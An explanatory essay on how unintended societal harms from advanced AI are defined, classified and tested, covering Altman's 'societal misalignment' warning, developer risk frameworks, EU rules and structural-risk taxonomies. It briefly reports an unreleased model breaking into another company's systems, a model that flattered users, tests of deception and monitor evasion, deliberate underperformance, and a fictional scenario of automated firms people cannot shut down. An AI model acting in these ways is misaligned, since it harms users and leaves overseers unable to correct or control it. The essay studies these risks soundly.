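# Unintended societal harms from advanced AI: how they are defined, classified and tested

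## What the warning about societal misalignment says and leaves out

Speaking by video link to the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, warned of "societal misalignment". He was describing a case in which AI systems are in wide use and society ends up worse off, though nobody intended harm. This differs from the fear that criminals or governments will misuse AI, and from the fear that an AI system will escape human control and seize power. Altman did not define the phrase, and it has no agreed definition, but the worry behind it is common among people who study AI.

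Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for artificial intelligence, asked Altman for one thing that kept him up at night and one that kept him going in the morning, according to the transcript published as *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots?* (2024). Altman said he found science fiction's disaster plots mostly comical and was less interested in murderous robots in the street than in "very subtle societal misalignments". An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) quotes him describing these as cases where the systems are out in society and "through no particular ill intention, things just go horribly wrong". He then turned to his hopes, and the conversation moved on to advice for teenagers.

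Altman did not say which system would cause the harm or how, who would suffer, how anyone would measure the damage, or by when it should appear. Nagpaul (2024), in the Fortune report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'very subtle societal misalignments' with AI*, added elections, misinformation and military operations as examples. These are the journalist's examples, and they fit a warning about unintended harm badly, since people who fake a candidate's voice act with ill intent.

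Altman's proposed remedy does not settle what he meant either. Earlier in the conversation, he had called for a global body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to decide what audits the most powerful systems should pass before release. Such audits suit a danger that lies within one system, but it is less clear what an inspector should look for if the harm appears only after millions of people have used a system that passed. In *"Societal misalignments" could pose AI dangers, OpenAI CEO says*, Axios reporter Ryan Heath called Altman a master of describing potential havoc while keeping regulators away from OpenAI's own workings. Heath may be right about the motive, but the worry could still be sound. Altman was answering a question on a video call, where it is hard to define terms carefully, so someone else has to supply the missing parts before evidence can support or undermine his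 warning.

### What kind of harm, and to whom

One thing the warning leaves out is the distinction between hazard, harm and risk, which *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) takes from safety engineering. A hazard is a condition in which some property of a system has moved outside its expected bounds and could lead to harm. Harm is the bad experience people have as a result. Risk, as engineers commonly use the word, combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. For example, if a model that scores loan applications approves one group far more often than another for no good reason, that is a hazard. The harm occurs when a family that should have got a loan is refused one. If the bank only ever ran the model on old applications, there would be a hazard but no harm.

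Researchers measure the hazard much more often than the harm. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed, in 257 articles, for checking AI systems against ethical principles. The collection stopped in February 2024, so it misses newer work. About 57% of the measures concerned the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while only a quarter concerned interactions between users and outputs. Many had no threshold for an unacceptable result and no link to where people experience the harm. A developer could therefore have had many measurements of a model but known little about how its use affected people.

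Harms also differ in who suffers them. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts it by whose interest it is. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of colour. A man they wrongly stop as a result suffers individual harm, and the harms to everyone in his position add up to collective harm. Smuha argues that the system also causes societal harm, because it sets back an interest that everybody in that country has, including people whom no camera ever scans, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. On Smuha's account, this societal harm goes beyond the sum of the individual cases.

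It is also the hardest of the three to show. Smuha notes that it tends to appear late and often builds up from many uses, each of which may look trivial. Many organisations contribute, so none feels responsible. An eroded rule of law is less visible than an oil spill. In *Collective Societal Risks*, a Swedish trade policy analysis, Lund finds that European Union rules deal with technical risks, illegal content and individual harm but largely miss the cumulative effects of AI systems that are each lawful.

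Tan, in a 2023 post for a London School of Economics blog, thought that Smuha had not clearly distinguished collective from societal harm, and proposed picturing people as dots and their relationships as lines. Individual harm damages one dot and collective harm damages many, but societal harm damages the lines, and it can do so between two people whom the AI system never touched. This picture suggests something to measure, such as trust or hostility between groups, though it fits polarisation better than it fits a weakened court. The phrase "societal-scale harm" usefully covers both damage to a society or its institutions and very widespread harm to individuals, and Altman could have meant either.

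### Whose goals the system serves

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals people want it to pursue, but this definition doesn't specify which people. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, meaning whoever builds and runs it. It is socially aligned if it also takes account of the welfare of everyone it affects.

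In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation model for a social network and sets it to maximise user engagement. The model succeeds but also sharply increases political polarisation, and when Mark finds out, he leaves it running. The model is directly aligned but not socially aligned, because it imposes an externality, which is an effect on people who never agreed to it and get no compensation. The polarisation affects even citizens who have never used the network. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sets a similar minimum, that AI assistants should not pass certain harms on to society in this way.

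A system can be socially aligned even if some people lose out. Korinek and Balwit allow that a system which creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having, if society would choose that trade-off. Societies often have no settled view on such trade-offs, so Korinek and Balwit count a system as violating social alignment only where its choices contradict something people generally agree on. A warning about societal misalignment therefore applies only to outcomes that most people would recognise as bad, which excludes much social change.

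Korinek and Balwit also tell a version of Mark's story in which the polarisation dismays him because he had not foreseen it. They discuss this version under direct alignment, since the goal he gave the model was too narrow to capture what he wanted. The country is equally divided in both versions, and Mark intends the division in neither, but in the first he knows about it and carries on. Altman's wording covers both cases, though they call for different remedies. Better forecasting would help the dismayed Mark but would not change what the indifferent one does, so he needs a rule or a fine.

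Intentions are also hard to use as evidence because, as Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, almost any bad consequence can later pass for an unintended one unless someone specifies the relevant intention before the outcome. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Given what was known at the time, the system has done what people wanted. If transformers later contribute to severe harm, a judge who looks only at results would have to call the system misaligned, with no rule for how many years to wait before deciding.

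*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) finds three uses of "alignment" in the literature: a system does its tasks reliably, it does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society, or it does not pursue goals that end in a takeover. Altman's phrase fits the second use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reserves "misalignment" for systems that knowingly cause harm against their developers' intent, for reasons that lie in the system or its training. By that definition, a chatbot that jokes about death because it has not been told its user is at a funeral has made a mistake but is not misaligned. Much of what worried Altman would also need another name.

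*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) goes further. It gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer has properly considered safety, usefulness and comfort. If such cars still lead to social unrest, the paper treats the unrest as a butterfly effect of technology in general, and no more an AI problem than the unrest that followed other inventions. This is partly a disagreement about labels, since the unrest is equally bad whatever it is called. But the distinction matters because redesigning the AI will not help if any labour-saving machine would have had the same effect. Anyone who blames AI therefore has to say what alternative they are comparing it with.

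### What a testable claim needs

Epidemiologists have long studied whether a drug or a chemical harms people when no experimenter decided who would take it, and they have a standard format for specifying the question. Clinical trials use PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcome). Observational studies replace "intervention" with "exposure", which gives PECO. *Identifying the PECO* (Morgan, Whaley and colleagues, 2018) sets out this format for environmental and other exposures. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, gives a typical question: in adults with type 2 diabetes, does one class of drug, compared with another, reduce the risk of hospital admission for heart failure? *HARmonized Protocol Template to Enhance Reproducibility of hypothesis evaluating real‐world evidence studies* (Wang, Pottegård and colleagues, 2022) adds a time horizon, which fixes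 when follow-up begins and ends. The template also makes it easier to compare a study with the ideal trial that would answer the same question.

Nobody could show the claim "AI advice will harm society" to be false, because it leaves open which harm will occur and when. A rise in divorces would fit it. If divorces fell, a defender could point to loneliness or household debt instead, and if nothing seemed to be getting worse, they could say the harm was still to come.

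Suppose instead that a company launches a chatbot for personal advice, and the worry is that people will quit their jobs because of it. The population could be employed adults in one country who apply for an account in January and say on the form that they want advice about work. That excludes students and pensioners, who have no job to leave, and people who only want recipes. It also excludes people who have already used the chatbot for a year. Anyone who had quit early on because of its advice would no longer count as employed, so the remaining users would make the chatbot look harmless.

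The exposure is access to the current version of this chatbot, so career advice from human coaches or other companies' chatbots no longer counts towards the claim. Toxicologists would want more detail. *A primer on systematic reviews in toxicology* defines an exposure by its route, duration and range as well as by the substance. A study of access alone would average over people who asked one question in January and people who used the chatbot for an hour every night, although their doses are very different.

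A high quitting rate among these people proves little without a comparison group. They were thinking about their jobs before they applied, and many would have left anyway. More people also quit during a boom, regardless of AI advice. If the company had too few servers for everyone, it could draw lots, admitting half the applicants at once and making the other half wait. Both halves wanted the advice and face the same job market, so neither explanation would account for a difference in their quitting rates. But some people on the waiting list will ask a rival chatbot, and to that extent the study would compare two sources of AI advice rather than test whether AI advice is worse than none.

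The outcome could be defined as leaving a job by choice, according to the employer's records. This excludes layoffs and survey answers about being tempted to leave. It also prevents someone defending the claim from switching to divorces if the job figures don't support it.

Finally, the test needs a time limit, say six months from the draw, so that no one can reply that the harm is still on its way. The drawback is that the slow harms Smuha describes would not show up so soon, and a null result at six months would not refute a claim about the next ten years.

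The vague sentence is now a specific prediction about employed adults in one country who applied in January for advice about work. Some are chosen by lottery to receive the advice, and the rest are put on a waiting list. The prediction is that a larger share of the first group than of the second will have quit their jobs within six months, by a margin the researchers name in advance. With enough applicants, evidence could show this to be false.

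This is a far smaller claim than the original. Quitting is not always a harm, since some people leave for better work, so the researchers would also have to track what the quitters earn later and whether they regret leaving. The figures cover only applicants, not the colleagues who take over their tasks or the unemployed person who gets the vacant post. To call any harm unintended, the researchers would also need documents from before the launch showing what the company was trying to do, because a recruitment agency, for example, might have built the chatbot to make people restless.

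Four views of unintended societal harm give different accounts of what Altman's warning leaves out. AI developers look mainly at what their own models might do to users and the public, and try to test for it. Researchers who study structural risk look at how incentives and relations between actors can lead to harm that no single actor causes. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces human participation. Sceptics reply that societies notice damage of this kind and correct it.

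Much of the disagreement is about the evidence on three questions: whether effects on individual users, like those of the advice chatbot, add up to harm to society; whether wide use of the same few models makes mistakes and ideas more alike; and whether anyone can trace an observed social change, such as fewer jobs for young workers, to AI.

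## What AI developers say could go wrong and what they test for

Altman's warning is vague, but AI developers can reasonably answer that nobody can list in advance every way a new technology will change a society. They argue that a company should therefore release its systems in steps, watch how people use them, measure the specific harms that appear and correct them while they are still small. Keeping a system in the laboratory would not reveal its effects on society, because it has none until people use it.

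According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company first trains and tests a model in sealed-off computing environments, then lets its employees work with it, and only then offers it to the public, with a safety review before each move. Developers can also correct problems quickly after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after launching it because the updated model flattered users.

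This approach suits harms that appear soon after release, in places the company monitors, and that the company can undo by changing the model. The harms that Smuha calls societal tend to appear late and have many contributors. Companies' usage records don't cover people who have never used a chatbot, even if chatbots have changed the politics of their country. By the time anyone notices such a change, the company may have replaced the model several times. Developers discuss societal harms, but most of their tests are for other things.

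### How Altman's warning changed

Altman returned to the subject a few months after Dubai, in a talk at Stanford University. An interviewer asked whether the biggest danger from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) would be a cataclysm or something more like TikTok's effect on attention spans. Altman said the subtle dangers worried him more, because people already know to look out for a cataclysm and put a lot of effort into preventing one (Stanford eCorner, *The Subtle Dangers of AGI*, 2024). He didn't think anyone had known to look out for the TikTok effect.

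Altman did name one worry. He wondered how fast society could adapt to something so new, and whether it would have long enough to work out a new social contract. This is more specific than what he said in Dubai because it explains how harm could arise, with change happening faster than society can adapt. But "social contract" could refer to taxes and welfare, to work, or to who gets to make decisions, and he didn't say how anyone could tell that society was falling behind. His one example of an overlooked harm was the interviewer's joke that TikTok has given everybody an attention disorder, which is not an established fact.

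In July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington, Sam Altman described how AI systems could take over by accident. They could become so much a part of daily life, and reason so much better than people, that society comes to rely on advice it cannot understand and drifts in a strange direction without anyone intending harm. He mentioned young people who felt unable to make any decision without consulting ChatGPT. This is the closest Altman has come to explaining how a societal misalignment would happen. People hand over decisions one at a time, each for a good reason, and the harm comes from their combined effect.

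He made the point more briefly on the podcast *Figuring Out With Raj Shamani*. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him as fearing that people "intentionally or accidentally" cede control of the future to far more capable systems and cannot recover it. He also feared that one person, company or country would become much too powerful. In October 2025, as OpenAI's video app Sora 2 spread, he told another podcast that he expected "some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology". Dataconomy (2025) reports that this included deepfakes, which people usually make deliberately.

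In September 2026 Altman posted on X about the same two dangers, this time with remedies. Mint quotes him calling a loss of human control "unacceptable" and saying the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. He said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a step is safe to take, before certain runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. He also backed independent checks on how companies manage risk.

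The warning has therefore become more concrete, partly by moving away from its original subject. Someone who imposes a worldview on the world does so intentionally. A safety case for a training run can address the danger that a model escapes its controls, but it's hard to see how it would address a public that has stopped making its own decisions, because in that case the model does nothing wrong.

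### What "some bad things" referred to

In October 2026, POLITICO's podcast *Decoded* asked Altman where he disagreed with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic. He said there was "a lot of daylight" between them, and that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. The quotation spread quickly, usually without the rest of the answer.

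The bad things Altman listed were major cyberattacks, misuse and fraud, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI*, a Romanian report on the interview. He would not restrict AI tightly enough to prevent all of these, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with it. He also objected to letting one company decide who may use the best systems and on what terms. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* adds that he wants stricter rules for some uses of AI and agrees with Amodei that companies should slow their work on the most powerful models.

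Altman excluded "the really catastrophic risks", among them a serious loss of control to AI, probably meaning that he refuses to take them. Mediafax and Digital Trends both read him this way, and it fits what he had posted on X a few weeks earlier. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* instead took him to mean that he does not believe in such risks.

Critics mainly objected that Altman was deciding the matter for other people. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, said that Altman should not be choosing which bad things humanity has to accept, and the privacy company Proton wrote that he was happy to accept them "as long as they happen to you". The Cybernews opinion piece *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* collects these reactions and gives hypothetical examples of harm, including wrong cancer diagnoses and voters being sent to the wrong polling station. It also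 assumes that Altman wants AI companies to face no liability, which doesn't follow from what he said.

Proton's jibe has a serious point. Altman defends the trade-off by appealing to people's agency. This argument works for a user who knowingly takes a risk for her own benefit, but not for her neighbour, who bears the risk without having agreed to it. Korinek and Balwit call this an externality.

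Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether the harms to accept included the loss of tens of millions of jobs or a mental health crisis among children. A warning about unintended societal harm should cover such outcomes, but Altman's remark does not settle whether they are acceptable. His examples of acceptable harm were mostly crimes and his examples of unacceptable harm were catastrophes, so they do not cover a slow decline in children's mental health.

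### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind say

Amodei has said more about this middle ground. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* ends its survey of risks with "indirect effects", a catch-all for what could go wrong even if AI systems obey people and nobody abuses them. He asks whether people might become addicted to conversations with AI, or join a religion that an AI system has invented. He imagines people who let an AI tell them what to do and say all day, and who live well but without freedom or pride in their achievements. In his account, ordinary business incentives and voluntary purchases could cause all of this. He also worries about very rapid advances in biology, and about whether people will keep a sense of purpose once machines do most things better.

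Amodei poses much of this as questions and offers no test for any of it. He hopes trustworthy AI will help people foresee and prevent such problems. That might work for some of them, but it is an odd remedy for people who already rely on AI too much.

Anthropic's proposals for regulation would not cover most of these effects either. According to Mediafax, the company told POLITICO that the proposals apply only to the most advanced models. That limit is sensible if the danger is a new biological weapon, which only the best models could help to design. But a companion app might keep people addicted with a cheap model that is two years old.

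The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with the model, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that reaches the threshold.

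This commitment concerns what a model does to people's minds, which few other thresholds do. But Google DeepMind classes it as misuse, which presupposes somebody who wants to manipulate. It would fit a government that uses a chatbot to swing a referendum better than it fits Amodei's addicted users, whom nobody set out to addict. Google DeepMind's earlier paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly recognised structural risks as a separate category but confined its proposals to misuse and misalignment.

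### How OpenAI chose which risks to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about why OpenAI tests for some risks and not others. This second version was published in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. The announcement came after one unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and another, Astra, had possibly reached the highest threshold for cybersecurity.

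The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each category, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it may open an unprecedented route. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

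Experts have divided the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from idea to release. OpenAI tests whether a model gives useful information at each stage, such as how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. A model reaches the High level if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This definition specifies a population, a comparison and an outcome, much as research questions in epidemiology do.

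To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria. Suppose chatbots' tendency to agree with their users makes the citizens of one country much more hostile to each other over ten years, but the hostility would fade if the chatbots behaved differently. Could a harm like this meet the criteria?

The risk must first be **plausible**, which means that someone can identify a causal pathway from the AI capability to a severe harm. Here, the pathway is that an AI could repeat people's opinions back to them, making them surer of those opinions and less patient with anyone who disagrees. Whether this happens is a matter for evidence.

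The risk must also be **measurable**, which is harder. OpenAI requires tests of a capability that closely tracks the potential for harm. A model's knowledge of laboratory methods can be tested before anyone uses the model, but a chatbot's effect on a country depends on how many people use it, for how long, and what they say to each other afterwards. The same model could be harmless with ten thousand users and divisive with a hundred million. A laboratory test could usefully show how far one conversation shifts one person's opinion, but that is very different from measuring the effect on national politics over ten years.

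OpenAI counts a harm as **severe** only if it causes thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Hostility, weakened courts and loss of trust are not in themselves injuries or financial losses, but they could lead to enough economic damage to qualify. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a political deadlock that cost it 1% of one year's output would do $300 billion of damage. The severity criterion doesn't require the damage to happen all at once.

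OpenAI requires the risk to be **net new**, meaning that nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021. Television and social media divided people well before then, but OpenAI counts an outcome as new if its scale or cost is new. The example might narrowly qualify, because nobody in 2021 could have afforded a patient, personal conversation with every citizen every day.

It fails the last criterion, that the harm be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it as soon as it occurs or that it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it. A harm that builds up over ten years and would fade after a change to the chatbots is neither. Because a risk must meet all five criteria, a slow, reversible harm cannot become a Tracked Category, however large it is.

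A good argument for this rule is that a company can wait and see when a harm can be put right later, and should save its most expensive precautions for harms that cannot. OpenAI adds that its other safety work deals with many risks below this threshold. But waiting only helps if somebody notices the harm and can act on it. A country that depended on AI advice could in principle stop using it, but that might be as hard as giving up cars. OpenAI's wording includes "feasible", and a remedy that nobody can bring themselves to use is arguably not feasible, so a slow harm of this kind might still count as irremediable.

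OpenAI has also applied the criteria generously. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". OpenAI names no particular injury, and the case for a pathway is no more detailed than the one for polarisation. Self-improvement is also the Tracked Category closest to Altman's worry at Stanford, since faster AI research would leave society less time to adapt. OpenAI's tests measure the speed of the research, but it has not promised to measure how society adapts.

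The safeguards have a similar gap. OpenAI plans them around two main ways severe harm could happen: a malicious user gets the model to help, or a misaligned model causes the harm on its own. The polarisation example fits neither, because the users are ordinary people and the chatbots do what those people like. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, such chatbots could be directly aligned but not socially aligned.

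### How persuasion left the framework and came back

OpenAI used to test for something close to this. The first version of its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, and recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and did not move persuasion to its Research Categories, a second list for capabilities that fall short of the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. That list includes nuclear weapons and a model's ability to underperform on purpose in tests.

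OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm in explaining that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and said that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with them by other means. It forbids the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports technical standards and state laws that help people see where content came from. It also said it would keep studying how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

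Fortune (2025) reports that several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the new version and for its clearer risk categories, while others had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

OpenAI is right that no single company can solve the problem of persuasion, which is a reason for others to act as well. It doesn't explain why OpenAI should stop running the test. The company that built a new model is still best placed to measure how persuasive it is before release. The alternative measures are also aimed at campaigners and forgers, so a label showing where a video came from doesn't help someone whose opinions have shifted over a year of private conversations with a model.

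A year later, on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for OpenAI's own approach. The new document covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the first three risks but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

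OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than tests before it. This is partly right, because the same persuasive paragraph could be written for homework or for election interference, and only its use shows which. Monitoring can find a hundred accounts that post the same lie, but it can't easily distinguish someone whose views are slowly changing from any other satisfied user. OpenAI also defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples, and the word "strategic" excludes changes that nobody planned.

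OpenAI treats loss of control more narrowly than Altman does. It uses the term to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and its tiers describe how well a model works on its own, deceives people and evades monitoring. In the accident that Altman described in 2025, people leave the system on because they can't manage without it, even though they might all know how to turn it off. Tests of the abilities in OpenAI's tiers would not detect this dependence.

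OpenAI's clearest response to that worry is in its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. One is human agency, so models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the document now lists three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. A model with enough users could avoid all three in every conversation and still leave a population less able to decide for itself.

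### What European law counts as systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harms. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because the models reach so many people, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on the model.

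The polarisation example could fall within this definition, which does not require malicious intent, deaths or a sudden event. However, the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If an older, weaker chatbot flatters people just as well, a company could argue that flattery is a problem of chatbots in general and not a systemic risk under the Act. A harm that nobody could reasonably foresee, which is the kind Altman said he feared most, would count only once it had happened.

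The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out duties based on the definition. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, the same four as in OpenAI's governance document. They must also look for other systemic risks from their own models. The examples the Code suggests include risks to public mental health, risks to democratic processes and concentration of power.

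That second duty offers the best opportunity in any of these documents to address the harms that Altman and Amodei describe, but it leaves a lot to each company's judgement. OpenAI lists only the four compulsory risks as the ones it currently addresses. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. But those figures apply to a single incident, so they don't cover hostility that grows over ten years. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report in which it justifies the risks, and it could use these reviews to look for slow effects.

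The table lists the harms that developers have named alongside what they have promised to do about them. A blank cell means the statement or document contains nothing specific.

| Who names it | Harm named | Measure | Threshold | Action promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman at Stanford, in Stanford eCorner | Society adapts too slowly to AI | | | |
| Altman on a podcast, in TechRadar | People cede control of the future and cannot recover it | | | |
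| Amodei's January 2026 essay | Addiction to AI, loss of freedom and purpose | | | |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, in CNA | Loss of human agency | | | Train models to help users make their own decisions |
| OpenAI's governance framework, from OpenAI | Harmful manipulation | | | Monitor use after release |
| Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework | Harmful manipulation | Early-warning tests of the model | Misuse could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm | Review a safety case before release |
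| OpenAI's governance framework, from OpenAI | Loss of control | Tests of autonomy, deception and evasion | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Preparedness Framework, from OpenAI | AI research accelerates beyond human oversight | Tests of research ability | High: like a mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | High: stronger security. Critical: halt until safeguards exist |
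| Preparedness Framework, from OpenAI | Biological and chemical attacks | Tests across five stages of making a weapon | High: real help to a novice. Critical: a new threat, or production without people | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt until safeguards exist |

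## Harm that no single actor causes

OpenAI plans its safeguards around a malicious user or a misaligned model. Some researchers think the worst unintended harms may involve neither. Many AI systems, companies and governments could each act reasonably and still together cause harm that none of them intended.

This danger is usually called structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed adding it to the two categories that most analysts then used, misuse and accident. They objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their example of a longer chain is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which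 historians still debate, this helped to start and widen the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that a risk is structural if it would have been much the same had one person or organisation behaved differently. By contrast, keeping a drone away from a terrorist reduces the risk of misuse, and a more careful engineer reduces the risk of an accident. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

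AI could make war more likely even if the fighting involves no AI. If AI helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, before it lost them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is.

Competition also affects how people build AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone. Investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared frequent braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

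This example only partly passes the test. An engineer who left the brake on would probably have saved a life, so one person's behaviour made a great difference to this crash. But leaving it on might have done little to reduce the risk of similar crashes, because the next engineer would have faced the same pressure. A single incident can therefore rarely show that a risk is structural. Comparing companies under more and less pressure would provide better evidence.

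Calling a harm "structural" can also excuse people too easily. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarks that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Uber was under real pressure, but somebody still chose to switch off the brake.

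### A taxonomy based on accountability

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort societal-scale harms from AI by who is responsible for the technology. For each harm, they ask up to five questions about the technology's creators.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company, mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
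| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Next question |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Next question |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Next question |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

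In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark creates a recommendation model that polarises a country. He is its sole creator, and he expects a model for a large social network to have a major impact. If he foresees no serious danger and is dismayed by the polarisation, the tree classifies the harm as worse than expected. If he knows about the polarisation and leaves the model running for profit, the harm is classified as willful indifference. If he had written the model as a hobby and it had spread across the internet, the harm would have been bigger than expected. If a dozen networks had each built a model that made the others' effects worse, responsibility would be diffuse. The tree therefore distinguishes harm that Mark didn't foresee from harm he knew about and allowed to continue, which Altman's phrase does not.

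The tree is exhaustive because every question has two possible answers, and each answer leads either to another question or to a type. Safety engineers use fault trees in the same way to check that they have covered every possible failure. Critch and Russell say that an exhaustive taxonomy isn't necessarily useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive, but it would help nobody. They chose to sort by accountability because it may show where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

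The questions are harder to answer for a real company than for Mark. Its engineers may expect trouble that its executives do not, in which case "the creators" have no single expectation. The harm also moves from one type to another when Mark reads about the polarisation and does nothing, although nothing has changed for the country. Critch and Russell allow for cases with no unified creator by including diffusion of responsibility as a hedge against gaps in the other types. But all five questions are about creators, and sometimes a technology's users matter more.

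### Four stories and how to test them

Critch and Russell illustrate their types of risk with fictional stories. Each story contains a mechanism that researchers could look for, though none is evidence that the events it describes will happen.

**The production web** is a story about diffuse responsibility. At first, software advises managers, who soon let it run their teams. Fully automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so companies that keep people in charge lose business. At this stage life improves in almost every country, because goods are cheap and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Then automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin to supply mainly one another. Auditors cannot follow what these companies do, and their own boards cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually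 the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but people depend on them too much to shut them down.

The scenario depends on fast, automated companies preferring to deal with each other, which would show up in trade records. Researchers could check whether these companies choose an automated supplier over a human-run one that offers the same price and quality. They could also measure the share of these companies' trade that is with each other. If that share grew only because there were more automated companies to trade with, it would be evidence of automation but not of a preference for automated partners.

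A closed loop of companies would not be harmful in itself, so to show harm, researchers would need cases in which owners or regulators tried to redirect the companies and failed. Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. That is a reasonable precedent for political resistance, but the resistance comes from the oil companies' human owners and managers. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is an attempt to explain how people could lose control without such opponents.

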